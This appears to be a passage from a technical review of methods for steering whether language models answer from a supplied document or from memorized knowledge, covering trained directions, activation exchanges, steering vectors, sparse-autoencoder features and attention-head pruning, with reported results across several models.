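The main dataset consists of paragraphs that a language model wrote in support of false facts, covering 23 kinds of relation. After fine-tuning on 2,048 examples, which changed only the attention layers, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached a pair accuracy of 90% to 95% in different evaluations. Without fine-tuning, it reached about 88% with ten worked examples in the prompt. Scores were lower on questions that needed an extra step of reasoning, and lower still on arithmetic. One arithmetic prompt redefines 5 as 9 and asks for (5 + 1)/2, so the answer is 5 if the model follows the context and 3 if it ignores it.

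### Finding where the instruction takes effect

To find the layers involved, the researchers copied the outputs of attention layers from one prompt of a pair into the other, always at the last position. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, which makes more than four billion possible sets, so they used a search that needs far fewer runs:

1. Starting from the first layer, copy more and more layers until the other prompt's answer becomes very likely somewhere in the network.
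2. Drop the earliest layers from the set for as long as this remains true.
3. If later layers suppress the answer again, add those layers one at a time until it wins at the output.

They tracked the answers with a *patchscope*, a method that has the model itself translate an intermediate vector into a word.

Copying layers 12 to 16 was enough to reverse the answer in both directions. But when the copied instruction was to follow the context, the context answer stayed unlikely until after layer 24. Minder and colleagues suggest that layers 12 to 16 bring in the instruction, and that later layers use it to load the matching answer. They also kept the instruction the same and swapped the answers, for instance by copying from a question about France into one about Italy. In these tests, layer 24 was necessary for both context answers and memory answers.

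This order fits the context answer better than the memory answer. In the same model, attention layers 13 to 18 bring in most of the memorized fact, so copying layers 12 to 16 may transfer some of the memorized answer, "Paris", along with the instruction to ignore the context. Other sets of layers could also produce the same switch, so the layer numbers found by the search are best read as a rough location.

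### Setting the value along one direction

Minder and colleagues then looked for a single direction in the residual stream after layer 16. Let $u$ be a vector of length 1 and $h$ the residual stream at the last position. The part of $h$ that lies along $u$ is $(u \cdot h)\,u$. During training, the researchers replaced this part with the corresponding part from the other prompt of the pair and left the rest alone:

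$$\tilde h_t = (I - uu^\top)\,h_t + uu^\top h_s$$

where $h_t$ comes from the prompt the model is answering and $h_s$ from its partner. They froze the model and adjusted only $u$, so that the exchange made the partner's answer as likely as possible.

To use the result as a control, they took the instruction out of the prompt and set the value along $u$ to a constant $c$:

$$\tilde h = (I - uu^\top)\,h + c\,u$$

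In two dimensions, if the activation is $h = (3, 4)$ and the direction is $u = (1, 0)$, setting the component along $u$ to $c = -6$ gives $(-6, 4)$. This overwrites the old value of 3, whereas adding a steering vector would shift it. The values used for Llama-3.1 were $c = 6$ for context and $c = -6$ for memory.

Setting this one value in the fine-tuned model gave a pair accuracy of 83%, compared with 95% with the written instruction. The same direction, without retraining, also worked in models that had not been trained on the task. In the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it gave 73%, well above that model's accuracy with the instruction. It worked even better in the base model, which has had no instruction training, when the prompt contained ten examples. Without examples, the base model scored zero. The direction had relatively little effect in a fine-tuned version of the base model.

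This transfer suggests that fine-tuning didn't create the direction. Minder and colleagues also measured the value along $u$ when they gave the model the written instruction without intervening on its activations. Versions of the model with a larger gap between the average values for "follow" and "ignore" did better at the task, with a correlation of 0.908.

They repeated the procedure in Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Gemma-2-9B, and each model needed its own direction. Steering again roughly matched or exceeded the scores with written instructions, and the correlations were above 0.87. Each direction also transferred from the fine-tuned model to the instruct and base models of its family. The constants were very different (5 and −5 in Mistral, −100 and 150 in Gemma), so a setting from one model can't be carried over to another.

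### Results outside the original tests

*Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used this method as a baseline for its own steering method. The table shows the baseline's effect on NQ-Swap, as the percentage of responses that contained only the memory answer or only the context answer.

| Model | Memory answers, steering towards memory | Context answers, steering towards context |
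|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 33.7 → 53.5 | 49.4 → 52.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 32.8 → 58.6 | 52.6 → 60.7 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 42.2 → 52.1 | 45.8 → 54.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.5 → 50.8 | 36.7 → 46.1 |

The method moved every model in the intended direction, but its effect was much weaker than in the original tests. Pushing Llama towards context made a difference of only 2.9 percentage points, which is discouraging for anyone who wants the model to rely on the documents it is given.

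Minder and colleagues note as a limitation that both fine-tuning and steering work better when the model can copy the answer directly from the context. For example, a context stating that (5 + 1)/2 = 7 is easier for the model to follow than one stating that 5 + 1 = 8, which leaves the model to do the division.

The direction also doesn't control everything that a model brings from training. *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution* (Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2025) studied tasks in which Llama 3 8B tends to give a common answer instead of the right one. When asked to count a row of identical letters, for example, it tends to answer with a multiple of ten. With steering towards context, accuracy fell from 11.5% to 9.5% for counting and from 12.8% to 3.9% for forming acronyms. Adding "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.2%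 and 46.3%. These findings don't contradict the original results, because a tendency towards round numbers isn't a memorized fact. But they show that a written instruction can change behavior in ways that steering with the direction cannot.

### Why a working control may not be the model's own

The training procedure optimized $u$ to change the answer, so it could have found a direction that does this when someone intervenes on it but that the model doesn't normally use.

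*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how this can happen. Suppose the activations for two prompts differ by 2 along a direction $a$ that later layers ignore, and do not differ along a direction $b$ that would change the answer. Neither direction explains why the prompts normally get different answers. If we exchange the activations' values along the diagonal $v = (a + b)/\sqrt{2}$, where they differ by $\sqrt{2}$, we add $\sqrt{2}\,v = a + b$ to one of them. This moves it by 1 along $b$, which may flip the answer through a pathway that was dormant in normal use.

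Makelov and colleagues found such directions inside feed-forward layers and argue that the residual stream, where Minder and colleagues worked, is less prone to the problem. But a milder version can occur there. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compared trained directions with copying the whole vector at the same place, which involves no training and so shows what the network itself passes on. For movie reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, one trained direction in the final layer's output moved the prediction about three times as far as copying the whole vector. One direction can have a larger effect than the whole vector if the rest of the vector has an opposite effect, as when contributions of +3 and −2 add up to +1. Most of the excess disappeared when the researchers trained the direction to match the network's own effect instead of maximizing the new answer's probability.

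Minder and colleagues used an objective that rewards a larger effect, so the strength of their control does not by itself show that the model naturally uses the direction. Two other findings are better evidence. Copying the whole residual stream at about layer 16 or later switched the answer, so the instruction's effect does pass through there. The values along $u$ also differ between the two instructions without any intervention. It remains uncertain how much the model's own choice depends on that difference.

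### Exchanging natural values

Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, designed a test that avoids training a direction on the outcome. They kept a false claim the same and changed how much authority the prompt gave it. One prompt presents the claim that the grass is purple as definite, and its partner presents it as an unverified rumor. In both cases, the researchers then ask the model for the color of the grass and compare the logits of twelve colors. The *authority gap* is the difference in how often the model follows the context in the two kinds of prompt.

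The direction for authority came from prompts in which the claim was true, so context and memory supported the same answer. At each layer, the direction is the average activation for high-authority prompts minus the average for low-authority ones. Because there was only one answer, the direction can't simply encode which of two competing answers the model is about to give.

Adding the direction at one layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct raised the share of rumors that the model followed from 14% to 76%, and subtracting it lowered the share of confident claims that the model followed from 90% to 6%. Directions derived from prompts about a source's credibility, cited evidence or general consensus each worked on the other two kinds of prompt. First-person confidence was the exception, since changing "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" hardly affected Qwen's answers, and the direction from that contrast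 had little effect.

The more informative experiment exchanged values that occur naturally. If $s$ is the authority direction, scaled to length 1, a rumor prompt receives the value from its confident partner:

$$h'_L = h_L + (s \cdot h_H - s \cdot h_L)\,s$$

The researchers also made the reverse exchange, and repeated both at eight layers during a run because one layer had a smaller effect. Their measure of success adds up the two changes:

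$$\text{gap closure} = \frac{(p_{L \leftarrow H} - p_L) + (p_H - p_{H \leftarrow L})}{p_H - p_L}$$

where $p_H$ and $p_L$ are the rates of following the context before the exchange, and the arrows mark the rates afterwards.

Gap closure was 68% in Qwen2.5-7B Instruct, 56% in Llama-3.1-8B Instruct and 30% in OLMo-2-7B Instruct. Swapping values along random directions had almost no effect.

These gap closure figures add the effects of the two exchanges, so a complete reversal of the two rates would give 200%. For example, if the model follows 90% of confident claims and 10% of rumors, and each exchange moves its rate by 27 points, the gap closure is 54/80, or 68%. On average, a single exchange reproduced about 34% of the authority effect in Qwen, 28% in Llama and 15% in OLMo. Shih and colleagues describe the results as reproducing 30% to 68% of the shift, but that range holds only for the two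 exchanges added together.

Random directions are also a weak control, because activations barely vary along most of them, so exchanging values along them changes little. The researchers therefore built stricter controls from directions along which real activations vary. In Qwen, the authority direction had seven times the effect of the strongest of these controls. In Llama, it had only 1.2 times the effect of one type of control, and in OLMo the difference was marginal. The evidence that unedited models use this particular direction is good for Qwen and rather weak for the other two.

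### Extra dimensions that failed their controls

One direction explains only about a third of the effect in Qwen, so authority might occupy several dimensions. Shih and colleagues tested this with up to three more directions at each layer, derived from differences between high- and low-authority conflict prompts. They fitted the directions on 36 subjects, such as grass, and tested them on 24 others. The average effect of an exchange rose from 33% of the authority gap with one direction to 69% with two and 84% with four.

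The improvement was no larger than what the controls produced. The researchers shuffled the authority labels, rebuilt the directions and repeated the test 99 times. With two directions, the shuffled version did at least as well as the real one every time, and with four it did so 66 times. In another control, they kept the original authority direction and replaced the second one with random mixtures from the same four-dimensional space. The real second direction did worse than the upper end of the range of results from these mixtures.

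The extra directions affect the answer, even for new subjects, but no evidence links them to authority. They may carry something closer to the answer itself, such as how strongly the model currently favors purple over green. Copying that information from another prompt would change the output, regardless of what caused the preference. Judged by effect size alone, the four-dimensional version would have looked like the better account of how the model chooses.

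### Moving a direction to another task

To test whether the authority direction is a general control, Shih and colleagues wrote a second set of questions, about what objects are made of. The prompts had the same structure, but none of the answers were colors. The table gives the gap closure in Qwen2.5-7B for directions from each task. The exchanged values always came from the task being tested.

| Task tested | Direction from the same task | Direction from the other task |
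|---|---|---|
| Materials | 57.4% | 8.5% |
| Colors | 73.6% | 21.4% |

The color direction had about a seventh of the effect of the materials direction on questions about materials, and was barely better than the strongest control, which reached 4.3%. Transfer in the other direction was clearer, at about 20 percentage points above its strongest control. (The color questions used the same subjects for finding and testing the direction, which may flatter the 73.6%.)

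The researchers then kept the materials direction and inserted values measured on color prompts. This closed 68% of the gap, compared with 8% when they broke the link between the values and the authority labels. The values therefore transfer between the tasks, even though the direction mostly doesn't. This result is weaker than it might seem, because the average value for high or low authority worked as well as values from individual prompts. The swap needed only a value of roughly the right size and sign, and the values happen to be on similar scales in the two tasks.

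A third test used one set of facts about US states and another about countries. A direction found with one set distinguished high from low authority in the other almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.995. But swapping values along that direction at any one of Qwen's 28 layers had little effect. The effect was at most 0.014 when transferring one way and 0.038 the other way, compared with authority gaps of 0.454 and 0.492.

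These small effects don't prove that the direction is irrelevant, because the researchers changed one layer at a time and the color result had required changing eight. They also added redundant sentences to the prompt, such as statements that each place is itself. The authority gaps fell to 0.120 and 0.065, yet the activations kept at least 90% of their encoding of authority. Authority was therefore still encoded but had largely stopped affecting the model's answers. The conflict probes raised the same difficulty. A monitor that reads authority from the activations would have missed the change.

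### One shared control or several

Lou and colleagues make the strongest case that a single direction controls the choice of source across datasets. They subtracted a model's average activation on questions with a conflicting passage from its average on the questions alone, then added the difference at one layer. A vector computed from NQ-Swap raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's rate of answers from memory from 15.8% to 83.9% on ParaConflict, but only from 35.7% to 38.9% on CounterFact. Steering in the opposite direction increased answers from context on each of four new datasets.

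However, their vector may partly encode whether the prompt contains a passage at all. A version built from passages that agreed with memory still raised the share of memory answers on ParaConflict from 15.9% to 72.6%, compared with 86.5% for the version built from conflicting passages. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.90. Much of this transferable control therefore seems to have little to do with choosing between competing answers.

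*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) gives direct evidence that models have more than one control over which source they use. The paper compared a direction based on a model's behavior with one based on whether a context was present, in models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The two directions shared only about 2% of their variance. When the researchers pushed the activations along one direction while continuously removing the other, the push kept its effect in three of four tests.

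The weak transfer between colors and materials doesn't rule out a substantial overlap between their directions. Suppose that a single useful direction exists and that an imported direction has a cosine of 0.38 with it. An exchange along the imported direction captures only 38% of the natural difference, and only 38% of what it writes back lies along the useful direction. The combined effect is $0.38^2$, or about 14%, close to the ratio in the materials test. A cosine of 0.38 is a substantial overlap in a space with thousands of dimensions, where two random directions are nearly perpendicular. Steering incurs only the second loss, which a developer can offset by steering more strongly. This could explain why steering directions often transfer while exchanges of natural values mostly don't.

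The two main studies also manipulate different things. An instruction to ignore the context specifies which source to use, whereas calling a claim a rumor gives the model a reason to doubt it but leaves the choice open. A model could process the two separately and combine them only late, or convert both into the same internal value early. We would then expect to find several directions for the reasons and one for the decision, which is consistent with the existing results.

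Both studies used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so researchers could test directly whether authority works through Minder and colleagues' direction. They would give the model confident claims and rumors while holding the value along that direction fixed. If the hypothesis is right, the authority gap should mostly disappear. If the gap remains, the model has at least one other way of choosing its source, and it could still reject a document because of its wording even after a developer sets the value to "context".

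## Steering with vectors and sparse-autoencoder features

Minder and colleagues had to train their direction, but a steering vector can also be the difference between a model's average activations on two sets of prompts. The researcher still has to choose the prompts, the layer, the token positions and the strength. Adding the vector once moves an activation by the average difference between the two sets, which gives a natural unit for strength. Shih and colleagues added four times their authority vector at one layer to make Qwen2.5-7B follow rumors. A push that large could favor certain words regardless of the context, so they checked its effect on all twelve colors in their test. The color named in the context gained the most in 76% of prompts, which suggests that the vector mostly favored whichever color the context named.

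### Inducing copying and restoring recall

Farahani and colleagues used a single vector to push models in both directions. They built it from facts covering 27 relations, such as birthplaces and owners. For each fact, they chose a false answer and had a language model write two short sentences containing it. Elkhorn Ridge, for example, is in Antarctica. The relevant sentence puts it in the Americas, while the irrelevant one says that the Americas have become a popular source of heirloom seeds. The vector is the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of sentence:

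$$v = \mu_{\text{irrelevant}} - \mu_{\text{relevant}}, \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ should make the model treat a relevant sentence as irrelevant and answer from memory. A negative $\alpha$ should make it copy.

They tested Gemma2-2B, OLMo-2-1B and T5Gemma-2B, which has separate parts for reading and writing, on factual questions from PopQA and EntityQuestions. To test steering toward recall, they gave the models a direct false claim about the subject, which the unsteered models almost always repeated. To test steering toward copying, they mentioned the false answer only in passing, as in "Official logs include the Americas entry", which the models normally ignored.

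Steering the model toward copying required a strength of only 3, worked at the subject, the false answer or the last token, and hardly affected fluency. Restoring recall required a strength of 30 and worked only at the tokens of the false answer. It also caused sharp spikes in perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is and a rough sign of garbled output. At a strength of 100, steering in either direction garbled the text.

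The vector seems to restore recall by interference. After steering at the false answer, attention to that answer fell in later layers, attention to the subject rose, and the memorized answer overtook the false one. Steering at the subject or the last token also reduced copying but did not bring back the memorized answer. The steering used thirty times the natural difference, which is far outside anything the model normally encounters, so this is weak evidence that an unedited model chooses memory the same way.

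The table shows the highest rates of exactly matching answers at any layer, in percent. Each cell gives PopQA first and EntityQuestions second.

| Model | Recall restored, question first | Recall restored, document first | Copying induced, question first | Copying induced, document first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 66 / 53 | 54 / 43 | 34 / 38 | 3 / 3 |
| T5Gemma-2B | 74 / 74 | 70 / 68 | 46 / 39 | 21 / 31 |
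| OLMo-2-1B | 25 / 36 | 52 / 54 | 15 / 17 | 8 / 10 |

These numbers come from the captions of the paper's graphs, and some differ from those in the main text. The main text gives 42% instead of 53% for Gemma2-2B's recall on EntityQuestions, and 54% instead of 46% for T5Gemma-2B's copying on PopQA. It also seems to describe the copying figures as rates of recall before steering. The captions are more plausible here, because the researchers had selected questions that the models could answer from memory.

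Farahani and colleagues conclude that copying is easier to induce than recall. This is true of the steering's strength, positions and effect on fluency, but in every comparison in the table, steering restored recall more often than it induced copying. When the document came before the question, as is common in retrieval systems, Gemma2-2B copied the false answer only 3% of the time.

The prompt may also explain part of the asymmetry. It told the models to copy an answer from the context if there was one and to use their own knowledge otherwise, so steering towards recall had to overcome an instruction as well as a false claim. Other studies don't show the same pattern. Bae and colleagues had more success steering towards memory on questions about capitals and on several programming tasks, and Minder and colleagues' direction moved Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct much further towards memory than towards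 context on NQ-Swap.

Neither direction would be easy to use in practice. To restore recall, a developer has to know which words in the document are the false answer, and could then just delete them. The copying direction is easier to apply, but copying is not the same as context faithfulness. A sentence about official logs does not support the claim that Elkhorn Ridge is in the Americas, so a faithful model should not repeat the name.

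### ContextFocus: steering only towards the document

Anand, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *ContextFocus*, tried to make models follow documents that answer the question. They ran the model on 1,501 questions from NQ-Swap, once with a passage and an instruction to use it, and once with the question alone. They used the average difference between the two runs as the steering vector, and added twice this vector at one layer to every token the model generated. They chose layer 13 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and layer 11 in Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 because steering worked best there on 200 other questions.

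They tested the method on ConFiQA, whose documents contain invented facts. The table shows the percentage of responses that gave the context answer. QA questions take one step, while MR and MC questions take several. MR has one false fact, and MC has more than one. The prompt is the one that presents the document as somebody's opinion. ContextDPO fine-tunes the model to prefer answers from the context.

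| Method | Llama: QA | Llama: MR | Llama: MC | Mistral: QA | Mistral: MR | Mistral: MC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 35.3 | 30.2 | 12.5 | 58.9 | 29.3 | 19.7 |
| Prompt | 70.4 | 36.9 | 30.0 | 66.3 | 42.0 | 37.1 |
| ContextFocus | 70.9 | 54.5 | 53.3 | 67.8 | 40.5 | 35.1 |
| ContextFocus and prompt | 77.5 | 48.9 | 48.6 | 75.1 | 51.4 | 50.6 |
| ContextDPO | 58.4 | 57.5 | 46.3 | 72.9 | 42.2 | 32.9 |
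| ContextDPO and prompt | 81.1 | 59.8 | 59.1 | 77.4 | 57.3 | 56.9 |

Steering doubled Llama's rate of context answers on the one-step questions and cut its memory answers from 32.3% to 9.3%, but the prompt raised context answers by almost as much. Steering clearly beat the prompt only with Llama on the harder questions, and adding the prompt there made steering's results worse. In Mistral, steering and the prompt worked better together than either did alone. With the prompt, fine-tuning beat steering in all six columns.

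ContextFocus takes much less computation than fine-tuning, though. ContextDPO fine-tuned on 13,500 examples, while ContextFocus changes no weights and adds one vector as the model runs. It also avoids the extra model runs that contrastive decoding needs. Anand and colleagues found that steering strengths above 2 visibly damaged the text and led to repetition.

Steering meant to make a model follow a document can also stop it from warning users about errors in that document. When a document credited John Williams with the score for *Titanic*, the unsteered Llama model replied that James Horner had written it and that the document was wrong. With steering, it named Williams without comment.

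It is also unclear what the vector represents. The two prompts differ in both the instruction and the presence of a passage, and a similar vector from Lou and colleagues seemed to encode mostly whether there was a passage. In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik argue more generally that steering vectors change how queries match keys, which moves attention away from important tokens and harms retrieval and reasoning. This would be a particular problem for a system that depends on reading documents. Their own method limits the vector so that attention to selected tokens stays the same.

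### What a sparse autoencoder does

A simple steering vector may change more than intended because most numbers in a model's residual stream contribute to many unrelated properties, and no single number represents "use the document". A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is designed to separate these properties by rewriting the residual-stream activation as a sum of a few *features* from a large dictionary.

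It consists of an encoder, which works out how strongly each feature is active, and a decoder, which adds the features up to rebuild the activation:

$$z = \sigma\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\bigr), \qquad \hat h = b + \sum_i z_i f_i$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, $f_i$ is the direction that the feature adds, and $\hat h$ is the reconstructed activation. The function $\sigma$ prevents negative strengths. Training brings $\hat h$ close to $h$ while keeping most strengths at zero. Llama3-8B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, and the SAEs used for it in the work described below have 131,072 features.

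Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one recognizable property, which would let them change that property without affecting others. However, a sparse autoencoder learns its features from unlabeled text, so it may not learn one for choosing between context and memory.

### SpARE step by step

Zhao and colleagues assumed that a group of features, rather than a single one, controls whether a model uses the context or memorized facts. Their method, SpARE, finds and edits such a group.

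As they did for their source probes, they grouped the runs with false passages by whether the model gave the context answer or the memory answer. They ran the SAE on the activation at the last token of each prompt and averaged each feature's strength within each group.

To select features, they calculated the *mutual information* between each feature's strength $Z_i$ and the source $Y$ of the answer:

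$$I(Z_i; Y) = \sum_{z}\sum_{y} P(z, y)\,\log\frac{P(z, y)}{P(z)\,P(y)}$$

This measures how well the feature's strength predicts which source the model will use. It is zero if the feature behaves identically in both groups. If the two answers are equally common, the maximum is one bit, reached when the feature is active before every context answer and never before a memory answer. In each layer, SpARE selects features from the highest score down until they account for a set share of the total score, 7% in Llama3-8B and 1% in Gemma2-9B. In Gemma2-9B, the selected features make up less than 0.05% of all features in the edited layers. A feature counts as a context feature if it was stronger on average before context answers, and as a memory feature otherwise.

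To steer towards memory, SpARE removes context features and adds memory features. Let $c_i$ be a context feature's average strength before context answers, and $m_i$ a memory feature's average strength before memory answers, with both set to zero for all other features. The amounts to remove and add are

$$z_i^- = \min(z_i,\, c_i), \qquad z_i^+ = \max(m_i - z_i,\, 0)$$

and the edited activation is

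$$h' = h + \alpha \sum_i (z_i^+ - z_i^-)\, f_i$$

To steer towards memory, SpARE weakens context features and strengthens memory features. If a context feature has an average strength of 3, SpARE subtracts 3 when its current strength is 5, but only 1 when its current strength is 1. If a memory feature has an average strength of 4, SpARE adds 3 when its current strength is 1 and nothing when it is 6. To steer towards context, SpARE subtracts from memory features and adds to context features in the same way.

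These limits fit each edit to the prompt, but they hold strictly only when $\alpha = 1$. Zhao and colleagues used $\alpha = 2$ in Llama3-8B, so the edit subtracts 2 units of a context feature with a strength of 1.

The formula changes the original activation $h$, not the SAE's reconstruction $\hat h$. When the researchers edited the features and used the decoder to rebuild the whole activation, accuracy fell almost to zero because the reconstruction loses information that the model needs. Adding only the difference preserves the rest of the activation, including what the SAE failed to capture.

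### How well SpARE works

The researchers edited four middle layers in the two Llama models and six layers in Gemma2-9B. The table shows the percentage of NQ-Swap answers that matched the intended source. ActAdd adds the plain difference between the two groups' average activations. The example prompts pair false passages with answers that show the model which source to use.

| Method | Memory: Llama3-8B | Memory: Llama2-7B | Memory: Gemma2-9B | Context: Llama3-8B | Context: Llama2-7B | Context: Gemma2-9B |
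|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 26.6 | 22.2 | 26.3 | 42.7 | 41.7 | 46.0 |
| ActAdd | 37.9 | 31.4 | 27.7 | 51.9 | 47.5 | 46.9 |
| Context-aware decoding | 33.7 | 31.2 | 41.2 | 65.7 | 54.7 | 63.1 |
| Example prompts | 43.7 | 31.7 | 43.1 | 73.4 | 63.3 | 70.2 |
| SpARE | 47.5 | 43.8 | 44.1 | 77.7 | 69.3 | 73.8 |

SpARE had the best result in every column, although example prompts came close in Llama3-8B and Gemma2-9B. It steered models towards memory less effectively than towards context, and the steered models still gave the memory answer less than half the time. On Macnoise, another set of questions with misleading passages, SpARE raised the share of context answers in Llama3-8B from 69.4% to 92.2%, but the share of memory answers only from 19.0% to 30.7%.

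Removing features without adding any made the model give neither answer. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that SpARE had removed the original behavior, but the edit could also have damaged the model's ability to answer. Adding features without removing any worked worse than not intervening. Making the same edit for every prompt, without the limits on what to remove and add, had almost no effect.

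Experiments with SpARE also help explain why the residual stream's values are more concentrated when a model uses the context. Steering Llama3-8B towards context at layer 15 made the values more concentrated from layer 19 onwards, and steering it towards memory made them less concentrated. This supports the view that concentration is a by-product of the model's choice between context and memory.

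About 128 examples are enough to find the features. Training the SAE takes the most compute. Public SAEs exist for Llama3-8B and Gemma2-9B, but the researchers had to train their own for Llama2-7B, which took about 300 hours on an A100 GPU for each layer. They tested only short answers to questions and don't know whether the method works for long texts or multi-step reasoning.

### Whether sparse features beat simple vectors

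Zhao and colleagues found that SpARE performed far better than the plain vector. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) compared the two approaches again in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* and found a much smaller gap. The table shows the percentage of cases in which steering succeeded in their test of knowledge conflicts.

| Method | Llama2-7B | Gemma2-2B |
|---|---|---|
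| No steering | 38.1 | 41.1 |
| Difference of averages | 63.6 | 60.3 |
| Direction from a linear probe | 65.4 | 42.4 |
| SAE features that differ most on average | 68.5 | 58.5 |
| SAE features selected by SpARE | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| SpARE's features plus similar ones | 71.3 | 60.1 |

Sparse features were about six points better than the plain vector in Llama2-7B and no better in Gemma2-2B. The Llama2-7B gap is uncertain because both results had a standard deviation of more than three points across repeated runs. Liu and colleagues describe their SAE methods as adding the same vector to every prompt. That worked well for them but hardly at all for Zhao and colleagues, so how carefully researchers set up each method may matter as much as whether it uses an SAE.

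The usual statistics for selecting sparse features don't pick out the best ones. When Liu and colleagues increased the number of selected features from 100 to 1,500, success leveled off or fell. They then kept the top 50 features and drew another 50 at random from the next 100. In some of their 32 attempts, the resulting set beat the original top 100. With that many attempts, a few would probably do better by luck, but the result shows that a feature's rank is only a rough guide to its effect.

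They suggest that SAEs often split one concept into several similar features, only some of which score highly, so they select high-scoring features together with others that point in similar directions. For knowledge conflicts, this raised success by only 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, offer a different explanation for why some features steer poorly. They distinguish *input features*, which respond to patterns in the text, from *output features*, which change what the model writes. To find output features, they amplify one feature while the model reads a neutral phrase such as "In my experience," and check whether the words associated with that feature become more likely. Few features in Gemma2-2B and Gemma2-9B scored highly as both input and output features.

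They tested this on AxBench, a benchmark of how well a method brings a given concept into the model's text. In the instruction-tuned Gemma2-9B, excluding features that had little effect on the output raised the score from 0.29 to 0.55 at layer 20 and from 0.39 to 0.47 at layer 31. The paper reports a two- to threefold improvement, but this seems to be relative to the lower SAE scores published with AxBench. A simple vector, computed as a difference of averages, scored 0.32 and 0.16 at these layers in the AxBench paper, so well-chosen features did better here. A written prompt scored about 1.07, far above both.

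The distinction probably matters for SpARE too, because mutual information can't separate a feature that drives the choice of source from one that is only correlated with it. But the output test would be hard to apply here, because it detects features that promote particular words, and a feature that selects the context should promote "London" in one prompt and "Google" in another. A better test would amplify each feature in several unrelated conflicts and check whether the answer given in the context becomes more likely in all of them.

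### SHIFT: a gate that adjusts to the input

A fixed vector pushes every answer in the same direction, even when the document is wrong. *SHIFT* (Li, Huang and colleagues), the original version of SPARK, instead trains gates that rescale each feed-forward layer's output to suit the input. The gates increase the model's parameter count by less than 0.01%. The paper calls this activation steering, although the method adds no vector.

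Training sets the gates, so a developer does not have to choose in advance whether to steer the model toward the document or toward its memory. Li, Huang and colleagues tested Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B on questions where only the document was right and on others where only the model's memory was. On average, the gates matched or beat the strongest alternative on both kinds of question.

They also tested the gates on ConFiQA, which was not part of the training. The gates raised the share of Qwen3-8B's answers that exactly matched the document's answer from 27.2% to only 28.6% on one-step questions, but from 21.3% to 30.3% on questions that needed several steps and had one false fact. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered these rates to 12.6% and 11.7%.

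The gates changed the late layers most, where more neurons behaved differently depending on which source was right. In Qwen3-1.7B, 61.7% of late-layer neurons did, compared with 0.8% of early-layer neurons. This could mean that the gates respond to how reliable each source is, but these neurons may also react to something odd about the false documents, as the conflict probes may have done.

SHIFT is harder to set up than a steering vector. It needs reinforcement learning, and users have to modify vLLM, the software that runs the model, to apply the gates. Its developers have not yet tested it thoroughly on the noisy documents that real searches return.

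## Pruning, scaling and reweighting attention heads

A steering vector changes the residual stream for every component that comes after it. Editing a few attention heads is more selective, and since heads carry the context answer to the last position, it acts directly on copying. A head's output $h_i$ at position $i$ combines information from the tokens it attends to, in proportion to its attention weights $A_{ij}$. This allows three kinds of edit:

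- *Pruning* sets $h_i$ to zero, so the head adds nothing.
- *Scaling* multiplies $h_i$ by a factor. Yu and colleagues did this to a single head, with a factor of −0.7.
- *Reweighting* changes the attention weights $A_{ij}$, so the head reads different tokens but processes them as before.

Pruning or scaling a head affects everything it carries, useful or not. Reweighting can be more precise, but it requires a way to identify which tokens should get more attention.

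### PH3: removing the heads that oppose one source

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, developed PH3, which prunes heads that work against the source a developer wants. They first ranked heads by how sensitive the output was to each one, using gradients. These scores mixed in the influence of other heads, so they switched to *path patching*. For a prompt that says the capital of France is London and then asks for the capital, it works as follows:

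1. Run the model on the prompt and record the output of every head.
2. Replace "London" with a placeholder for an unknown word, run the model again, and record the outputs.
3. Return to the original prompt. Give one head its output from step 2 and hold all the others at their outputs from step 1.

In ordinary activation patching, later heads can react to the change. Here they can't, so a head gets credit only for what it sends to the output directly or through feed-forward layers. Its context score is

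$$S_c = \bigl(P(\text{London}) - P(\text{Paris})\bigr)_{\text{original}} - \bigl(P(\text{London}) - P(\text{Paris})\bigr)_{\text{patched}}$$

averaged over many prompts. Suppose the model gives London 70% and Paris 20%, and patching one head changes this to 40% and 50%. The gap falls from 0.5 to −0.1, so the head scores 0.6 and strongly favors the context answer. A head with a negative score works against it. The memory score reverses the two answers, and its corrupted prompt hides "France" instead of "London".

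PH3 prunes the heads with the lowest context scores to favor the context, or those with the lowest memory scores to favor memory. It leaves the helpful heads unchanged, so the chosen source prevails because fewer heads work against it. Jin and colleagues tried pruning between 1% and 15% of heads and used 200 development examples to choose the share. For knowledge conflicts, pruning 5% of heads usually worked well. In GPT-2 XL, that is 60 of the 1,200 heads.

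The researchers tested eight models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters from the GPT, OPT, Pythia and Llama-2 families. When a question about a capital city came with a false statement, the models on average gave the answer from memory 49.7% of the time and the answer from the context 50.3%. Pruning heads chosen by path patching could raise the average for memory answers to 93.7% or the average for context answers to 88.8%. Pruning by gradient scores raised them to only 72% and 56%, so path patching evidently found better heads to prune.

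Written instructions could make the models follow the context but not ignore it. Telling them to ignore it cut answers from memory to an average of 21%, far below the rate with no instruction. Telling them to follow it produced 85% context answers, almost as many as pruning, and combining this instruction with pruning produced 98%. Pruning was therefore most useful for restoring answers from memory, at least in older models like these, most of which had no instruction training.

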